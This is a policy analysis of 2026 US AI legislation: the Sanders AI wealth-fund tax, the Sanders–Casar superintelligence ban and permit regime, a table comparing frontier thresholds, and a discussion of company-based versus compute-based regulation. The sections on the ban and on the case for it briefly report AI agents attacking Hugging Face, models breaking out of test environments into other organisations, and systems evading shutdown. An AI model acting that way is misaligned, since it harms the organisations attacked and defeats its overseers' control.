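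## The Sanders bills: a tax on "systemically important" AI and permits for advanced models

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed two bills in 2026 that go well beyond anything OpenAI or Anthropic has requested. The first would give the public half ownership of much of the AI industry. The second would ban superintelligence and halt work on advanced models until a new federal department could issue permits for it.

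### Who counts as "systemically important"

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would put an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity". The phrase comes from bank regulation, but the bill uses it only in titles and headings and never defines it. The tax would apply to any "applicable AI company", meaning a corporation or partnership with more than $200 million in yearly gross receipts from AI businesses. The bill treats companies under common control as one company.

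Four kinds of business count:

- AI data centres;
- chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centres or for training and running models at scale;
- developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 operations;
- researching or making advanced robots that work at least partly without human control.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and the big cloud companies would clearly be covered. So would a maker of warehouse robots with $250 million in sales, although its collapse would hardly disturb the economy. A laboratory that had trained an extremely powerful model but sold nothing would owe no tax. The definition of a data centre is broad. A site drawing more than 20 megawatts counts if it has liquid cooling or can supply 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, even if it is used only for weather forecasting.

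The $200 million test applies automatically, like the asset threshold for large banks, so no official would decide whether a particular company was important, as happens when nonbanks are designated. The Treasury Secretary would write the tax regulations and adjust the compute threshold every year, in coordination with the Commerce Secretary, to keep it equivalent to 10^25 operations as training methods improve. If developers learned to get the same result with half the computing, the threshold would presumably fall to 5 × 10^24. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

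To help the Treasury find covered companies, the bill would require large business customers to report what they spend on AI and whom they buy it from.

### A tax paid in shares

A covered company would pay the tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the government 50% of its equity. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government. An investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%. The existing owners would bear the cost, since the company would lose no cash.

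The government would receive half of each class of shares, including the special class with extra votes that some founders use to keep control.

The Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, published in the Los Angeles Times, calls this a one-time tax, but the bill also taxes shares issued later. If the same company gave its staff 10 million shares the following year, it would owe the government another 10 million. Raising money from new investors would dilute existing owners twice as much as it does now. A company that underpaid would owe enough shares to give the government a 60% stake, and therefore outright control.

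The bill would also break up covered companies that do anything besides AI. Within 90 days, the Federal Trade Commission would have to make each one separate its AI business from the rest, and the tax would then apply only to the AI business. Banking law similarly keeps banks out of most other commerce. Under the bill, Google's parent would have to split its AI work from its advertising business, and 90 days is an unrealistic deadline for dividing a company of that size.

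Shareholders would almost certainly sue. They could argue that taking half a company, even if Congress calls it an excise tax, is a seizure of property for which the Constitution requires compensation.

### What the fund receives and who runs it

The shares and any income from them would go into a public trust fund. Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, on direct payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing. If the shares were worth $1 trillion, that would be up to $50 billion a year, or about $150 for each person in the country. Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites as a model, paid each resident $1,000 in 2025.

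Even the $150 might not be paid. The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends, and fast-growing AI companies tend to pay small dividends or none.

Sanders argues that public ownership is justified because AI companies built their products from books, journalism, code and conversations that the public created. The bill lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of the general idea. OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed public wealth funds and Musk has proposed government cheques, but none of the quoted proposals mentions giving the government half of a company.

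A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI within the Treasury would run the fund. The president would choose the members from lists that congressional leaders supply, and the Senate would have to confirm them. One member would need AI experience, and another would represent public safety or national security. Members could not own AI shares, and they could not work for a covered company for five years after leaving.

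### Whether the tax brings any safety supervision

The bill does not require safety tests, permits, incident reports or inspections. It borrows vocabulary from bank supervision but little else, and it omits the capital requirements and failure plans that accompany bank designation. Its closest link to the financial crisis is a clause that forbids using the fund to rescue a failing company.

Ownership could still give the government some influence over safety. The commission would vote the fund's shares and put as many directors as it could on each company's board. "Public safety" is one of the commission's five goals, along with worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Directors could pursue these goals even at the expense of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. If a company's testers warned that a new model could attack hospital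 networks, the commission's directors would probably see the warning and could vote against releasing the model.

This power is real but unreliable. The bill does not rank the five goals, and half the votes may not be enough to win. The commission also could not vote its shares in a way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies. This antitrust rule is sensible, but it might stop the commission from making two laboratories delay dangerous models together when neither wants to wait alone. Because the fund grows when AI shares rise, the government would also have a financial reason to avoid delays.

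### The ban on superintelligence

Sanders' second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, addressed safety much more directly. He announced it on 3 September 2026 with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

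The definition of superintelligence changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from 3 September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September the system had to exceed human abilities across most domains, according to the press release that Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system that only equalled an able human at most work would have met the first definition but not the second. Both versions also cover a system able to disempower humanity, whatever its general intelligence.

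The ban would also cover owning or funding superintelligence, and systems that show warning signs of it. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report, lists these signs as evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and recursive self-improvement. By those criteria, the ban could affect existing systems, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The new department would supervise the removal of such abilities, so a developer might be able to repair a model instead of destroying it.

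Prosecutors would struggle to apply the definition. Computers already beat people at many mental tasks, and there is no agreed test for when a system exceeds them at "most". Testing whether a system could overthrow the government is harder still. A developer facing prison could argue that the law was too vague for it to know what was forbidden.

### The pause and the permits

The bill's pause and permits apply to advanced AI systems, generally defined as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this figure every year. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes this as total authority to define "advanced". Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would require Congress to approve any such change.

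The threshold is a tenth of California's, low enough to cover GPT-4. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run at the threshold costs about $11 million. Press accounts mention no revenue or spending test, so the bill would apply to many companies besides the largest.

A developer would go through these stages:

1. At first, nobody may train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one that is not already public. This pause lasts until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has written its safety rules.

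2. After the pause, a company needs the department's authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models.

3. The department inspects each model, and the company needs a further approval before deploying it.

4. The department keeps monitoring the model. It can order the company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or make it inoperable.

Permission would almost certainly cover both training and deployment, although press accounts differ on training. The Associated Press article mentions federal approval only before deployment, while Wilkins describes credentials for working on advanced AI at all. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the source for the second and third stages above, describes both permissions. The Associated Press may have left out the earlier one, and a bill that begins by banning training is unlikely to leave it unregulated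 afterwards. It is less clear whether a company would need a new authorisation for each training run. Tom's Guide reports that a company could lose its authorisation to operate, which suggests that the first permission would apply to the company and the second to each model.

Wilkins also reports that laboratories would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. Officials could then check a company's compute figures against its machines, which no American regulator of AI can do today. This would resemble bank examination more than California's system of filed reports.

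The pause has no fixed end date, and "fully staffed" is an odd condition for ending it. New York took nine months from the governor's first signature to hire one full-time employee for its much smaller AI office. A Senate that refused to confirm a secretary, or a Congress that withheld funding, could keep the pause going for years without voting for it. The ban on modifying models could also stop a company from retraining a public model to fix a dangerous flaw.

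### Prison and forced dissolution

Company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke certain provisions. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. It is easier to prove than wilful violation, which carries up to ten years in prison under the FRONTIER Act. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The sponsors compare the prison term with existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

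A company could lose its authorisation, intellectual property and other assets. It could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that permanently dissolves a company and cancels its charter. Unlike a $1 million fine, dissolution would deter even the richest developer. But it would also punish innocent customers and staff, so officials might hesitate to use it for anything less than a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence.

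### How the permit differs from the 2023 licence

When Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licence in 2023, they assumed that companies would go on building more capable models, provided they had proper programmes for testing and managing risk. Sanders and Casar assume that work should stop until the government knows how to make it safe. Under their 2026 bill, developers would have to wait if the government were slow to set up its regulator, whereas under the 2023 proposal they could have expected to continue in the meantime.

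The 2023 framework also did not ban any category of model outright. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, even a developer with excellent security and perfect test records could not get a permit for superintelligence. If the ban worked as intended, permits would allow AI to advance only up to that limit.

### The case for and against the bill

Sanders argues that the companies have shown they cannot control their products. Besides the Hugging Face attack, his office cited three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into from test environments, and a Meta model that hacked another company after someone misconfigured a test. It added that AI companies had promised to pause if development became unsafe but had taken no "meaningful steps" to do so. Anthropic's later decision to postpone its next training run is a meaningful step, but a short voluntary delay does not show what the company would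 do if a rival were about to overtake it.

Some people inside the industry agree with Sanders. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Their support is evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but it does not show that this bill would reduce it.

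The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, responded on the day of the announcement, before the sponsors had introduced a text. Its president, Daniel Castro, said that better AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). This is a strong argument against a long pause at 10^25 operations, which would stop ordinary improvements to many existing products. It is a weaker argument against the ban, because much of the medical benefit could come from systems far from superintelligent.

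ITIF also warned that a ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the risks. Sanders replies that the two countries can negotiate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons, and the bill directs the government to seek international agreements. But the bill would start the American pause before any agreement with China, whereas Reagan did not give up American missiles until the Soviet Union had agreed to give up its own. The sponsors could answer this objection by tying the length of the pause to progress in the talks, although that would weaken a measure they consider urgent.

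### Prospects after the November elections

The superintelligence bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and both versions were still in committee after the elections. The day after Democrats won both chambers, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the House bill's original sponsors, called for a pause and a ban to top the party's agenda "on day 1". The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January.

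It is unlikely to become law then either. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would need Republican votes in the Senate, and President Trump, whose June order disclaimed mandatory licensing, would probably veto it. Democrats are not united either. Wilkins is unsure whether moderate Democrats will support the bill, and Ted Lieu already has a narrower one, the AI Kill Switch Act.

Voters showed hostility to the industry. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres passed with restrictions. But these campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services, so voters who opposed data centres did not necessarily want to stop AI research.

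The Senate could pass the tax part of the wealth fund bill by a simple majority, because a budget process called reconciliation allows this for some tax measures. Reconciliation rules would probably exclude the forced break-ups, which are mainly regulation, and the president could still veto the rest.

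## The thresholds and powers compared

Most of the US proposals start from the same threshold, 10^26 training operations, but differ on what should happen to a company that crosses it. The table compares them on the five questions that separate bank supervision from lighter rules. For each proposal, it describes the latest version whose terms were known at the end of November 2026. The first row covers banking for comparison.

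| Measure | Who selects, and by what test | Permission needed | Supervisor with access | Who pays | Who can order a stop | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking law | Assets for banks; a Council vote for nonbanks | A charter, but not for each loan | Federal Reserve examiners | The companies | Federal Reserve, with two-thirds of the Council | In force |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | "Sophisticated" models and high-risk uses; no figure | Yes | Independent body with audit power | Not stated | Not stated | Never a bill |
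| Biden's reporting order, 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biology | No | None; written answers only | No fee on developers | Nobody | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Romney group's bill, 2024 | 10^26, and general-purpose or for a sensitive field | No, but officials could object | Commerce office; developers run the tests | Taxpayers | Commerce Department, before release | Expired in January 2025 |
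| California's SB 53 | 10^26, plus $500 million in revenue for full duties | No | None | The state | Nobody | In force |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | 10^26 | No, but testing is compulsory | Energy Department, with access to weights | Existing budget | Nobody, on safety grounds | In committee |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | No, but large developers register | State office without inspection rights | Large developers | No express power | In force from January 2027 |
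| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers with $500 million in revenue | No, but large developers register | Private auditor from 2028 | Large developers | None apparent | Mostly in force from January 2027 |
| Trump's testing order, June 2026 | National Security Agency director, by a classified test | No | None; access is voluntary | Existing budget | Nobody | In force |
| Commerce letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Commerce Department, case by case | Yes, for foreign users | None | No fee | Commerce Department, in effect | Withdrawn after 18 days |
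| FRONTIER Act | 10^26, then revenue and AI spending | No, but large developers register | Licensed private auditor for the top tier | Developers pay auditors and a filing fee | Commerce Secretary | In committee |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | "Most advanced capabilities"; no figure known | No licence reported | In dispute | Unknown | The government, subject to a court challenge | Not introduced |
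| Anthropic's draft bill | 10^25, plus AI revenue or research spending | No | Registered private evaluators | Developers may pay evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Not introduced |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10^25, adjusted yearly | Yes | New federal department | Not reported | The department | In committee |

Only the 2023 framework and the Sanders–Casar bill would generally require developers to ask permission. More of the proposals include a power to stop a model, but no AI law in force includes one. The only federal order that has taken a frontier model off the market relied on export controls.

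Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria (ARI, 2026). "Regularly" is hard to confirm, since the best-documented cases by then were Anthropic's suspension and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But the complaint about criteria is fair, because officials had published none for either case.

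ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also argued that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This is right about the FRONTIER Act in a narrow sense, because the act does not expressly require a developer to fix safeguards that its auditor finds inadequate. The Sanders–Casar bill, announced in September, would go further by letting a department withhold approval or order changes.

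Most of the entries in the Senate draft's row could still change. In late October, the financial news service Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold.

### Three invented companies

Small differences between the thresholds matter a great deal to particular companies. Take three that operate in both California and New York:

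- Alder has $60 billion in annual revenue, mostly from AI, and spends $15 billion a year on developing it. It has trained several models above 10^26 operations.
- Birch has never sold anything. It spends $2 billion a year on AI development and has made one training run of 2 × 10^26.
- Cedar has $700 million in annual revenue, mostly from AI, and spends $300 million a year on developing it. Its largest run took 5 × 10^25 operations.

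Anthropic has not published its draft bill, but it told Reuters that the bill represents its June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The example therefore uses the framework's test, which Quartz (2026) gives as 10^25 operations plus either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
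| SB 53 | Full duties | Basic duties | No duties |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Full duties, registration and a share of the office's costs | Basic duties | No duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Top tier, with a licensed auditor | Lowest tier | No duties |
| Anthropic's draft | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

Alder is easy to classify, although its place in the top federal tier depends on its spending as well as its sales. A retailer with $60 billion in revenue would be in the lowest tier if it had spent $800 million on AI over three years and trained one model using more than 10^26 operations.

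Cedar has no duties under three of the four measures, but this could change quickly. If its training runs grew fourfold a year, like the largest ones, they would double in six months. Once Cedar started a run above 10^26 operations, it would have the full duties in both states because of its revenue. Birch would still have only the basic duties, even if its model were larger.

Birch is the hard case because it can afford to build a very powerful model but meets no test that uses revenue. If it kept its model for internal use, it would not have to publish a transparency report under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act. It also would not need a safety framework or an audit, or have to send officials summaries of the risks from internal use. California and New York would require it to report serious incidents, but both laws fine only large developers.

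The FRONTIER Act would be somewhat stricter with Birch. The company could pay up to $1 million a day for failing to report an incident, and the Commerce Secretary could order it to stop using a dangerous model internally. But the Secretary might not hear of the danger in time, because only licensed auditors have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, and Birch would not have a licensed auditor.

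The Under Secretary could not solve this by lowering the $50 million revenue test. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary must cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but may only raise the thresholds.

Lawmakers have good reasons to use revenue, which is easy to check and spares start-ups that could not afford the paperwork. Neither reason applies well to Birch, a private company with no sales. It has no revenue to verify, and a $2 million audit would be a thousandth of its annual spending. A company like Birch is plausible. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion when it had no product on sale, though outsiders do not know how large its training runs are.

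Anthropic's framework covers Birch because a developer can meet the threshold through spending instead of revenue, but penalizing Birch would still be difficult. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that penalties would depend on global annual revenue. Birch has no revenue, so the law would also need a minimum fine or a penalty based on spending.

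### Regulating companies or models

How a law treats Birch depends on whether it measures the company or its models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for measuring the company. Dean Ball is a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a law professor. Their sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. It would cover Alder and Birch but not Cedar.

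Training compute may be becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI trained its o1 models, released in 2024, to reason before answering, and they do better with more computing time for each question. A small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A threshold based on training compute does not count computing done after training.

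Counting the operations could also get much harder. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, a regulator has to decide whether that use counts as training. A developer might also use a very large model to discover a more efficient design, then build an equally capable model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the new model should also be covered because a covered one helped to invent it. States could answer these questions differently, so a model might fall under the law in California but not in New York.

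The strongest argument for regulating whole companies is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign spy could steal a training method and use it to build a powerful model elsewhere. A company might own one model that can carry out long tasks on its own but knows little about pathogens, and a weaker model trained on sensitive biological data. Each could look acceptable in its own tests, but together they could help someone make a weapon, and a regulator would have to look at the whole company to notice the danger.

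Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure of internal controls can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after shipping it, so it makes sense to approve drugs one by one. The comparison with banks works for a model that a company runs on its own servers and keeps updating, but less well for published weights, which the company no longer controls, like a drug that has already shipped.

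Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject regulating mainly by use, which Governor Newsom had seemed to favour when he vetoed SB 1047. If training makes a model deceptive, its users can rarely detect or fix the problem. Rules on use also reach far more businesses. Under one Texas bill they examine, an employer might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. By contrast, McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) says the frontier rules in the June federal draft would not apply to most companies that simply use AI.

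One argument for compute thresholds is that compute still indicates how capable a model is. Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to do better on benchmarks. Compute is also more closely tied to danger than spending is. A company can spend $1 billion on salaries and failed experiments without producing anything powerful, whereas a completed training run of 2 × 10^26 operations has at least produced a very large model.

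Spending thresholds also raise counting problems. Ball's draft statute counts research spending as standard accounting rules recognise it, while the FRONTIER Act counts money when a company pays or owes it, regardless of the accounting treatment. If a laboratory bought $1.5 billion of chips for training and spread the cost over five years in its accounts, the FRONTIER Act would count the full $1.5 billion at once, while Ball's draft would probably count $300 million a year. Accountants do have long experience of auditing spending figures, and there is no equivalent for compute counts.

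Companies could also try to split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that splitting would be obvious with so few frontier developers. Ball's draft statute would make splitting harder by treating a 25% voting stake as control, but that rule could also combine a start-up's spending with that of a large minority investor.

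The hardest objection to a company test is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. If a model that was inexpensive to develop could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a $1 billion spending test would not cover its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and offer only a partial answer, which is to invest in society's defences. A fixed compute threshold of 10^26 operations would probably not cover such a model either, so the objection supports separate rules for biological models more than it supports a compute threshold.

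SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all combine the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered a combination sensible as an intermediate step, provided the duties covered the whole company. The FRONTIER Act meets that condition only in part, because a developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. Alder could leave a small reasoning model out of its framework, however capable the model was.

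A combined test is the best of these options, but spending should be an alternative to revenue instead of an extra condition. This change to the FRONTIER Act would put Birch in the middle tier, which requires a framework and a yearly audit, and would add no duties for small firms.

### How many models exceed 10^26

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, probably crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations, though some commentary still says that no model has. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about ten models would exceed the threshold by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030.

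These figures are projections, and no official count exists. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act expressly requires them to report it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had found more than 30 models above the lower threshold of 10^25. To find candidates it didn't already know about, it searched for models that scored at least as well on tests as the weakest models known to exceed the threshold. This is a reasonable way to find large models that nobody has announced, but it will work less well as developers achieve the same scores with less compute.

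A fixed compute threshold that covers only frontier models one year can cover dozens of ordinary products three years later. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* found only two models from 2020 that took more than 10^23 operations to train, but over 40 from 2023. Epoch's researchers conclude that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

Raising the threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable, but leaves more models uncovered as better algorithms make the same abilities possible with less computing. California's yearly review could recommend raising or lowering the threshold, and National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) predicts that the definitions will expand over time.

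A growing number of models adds less work for a regulator when the main duties fall on companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at between five and ten in 2025. If five companies release 40 models, a regulator has 40 transparency reports to read but only five safety frameworks.

Another option is a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as a tenth of the size of the largest training run so far. It would not need a new law each time the frontier advanced. But applying it would require knowing the size of the largest run, which would mean bringing back the kind of reporting that ended in January 2025.

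### What the proposals lost

Policymakers have usually dropped the power to refuse or ban a release before any other. Both groups of senators that proposed a licence left that power out of their bills, and California and New York gave up their release bans. The White House moved from discussing drug-style approval to a voluntary scheme within a month.

Independent checks were nearly as likely to be cut back. Lawmakers removed yearly audits from the California and New York bills, and the FRONTIER Act kept the June draft's licensed auditors only for the top tier.

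The duties to publish documents survived most of these changes, probably because the largest developers already published something similar. The 10^26 threshold was even more durable, staying almost unchanged from 2023 to 2026 while lawmakers argued about revenue, fines and audits.

Illinois enacted the yearly audit that California and New York had dropped, and IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the June federal draft built on the Illinois requirement. The FRONTIER Act also gained an emergency power to stop a model, broader incident reports and a shorter reporting deadline. Its sponsors introduced it the week the Hugging Face attack became news, which suggests that a public failure can lead legislators to strengthen proposals they would usually weaken.

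The trend since then has been mixed. Representative Trahan's outline would leave stricter state laws in place, and Dario Amodei asked for more in his November essay than Anthropic's own draft bill does. But Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks.

### No power to designate a company

Under the texts made public so far, companies enter the heavier tiers of supervision automatically. No official or body can place a named AI developer in one because of its importance to the economy, as the Financial Stability Oversight Council can do with financial companies. The Senate draft and Trahan's revised bill, which are not public, could differ.

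A few existing powers come close. The director of the National Security Agency can designate models under Trump's June order, but only for their hacking ability and within a voluntary scheme. The Commerce Department's June letter and the Pentagon's supply-chain designation both named Anthropic, but neither was based on how much the economy depended on the company. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would also have to name a developer, but the Commerce Secretary would first have to find that one of the developer's models posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

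The Sanders tax bill takes the term "systemically important" from banking, but it does not give officials the discretion that bank regulators have to decide which companies qualify. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that European officials can designate even smaller models directly. That power applies to models rather than companies.

Discretion would solve the problem of Birch by letting an official designate the company before its first sale. But discretion would also give officials another way to punish a company they disliked, which critics suspected them of doing in June. A Council vote and prompt court review would reduce that danger, and banking law already provides both for nonbanks.

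Of the American proposals, only designation measures how badly a developer's failure would hurt everyone else. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies use, and that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. An attack on it could disrupt much of the economy even if the model could not help anyone build a weapon. Revenue measures that dependence only roughly, so Alder would have the same duties whether its customers used its models to run payment systems or to write birthday cards.
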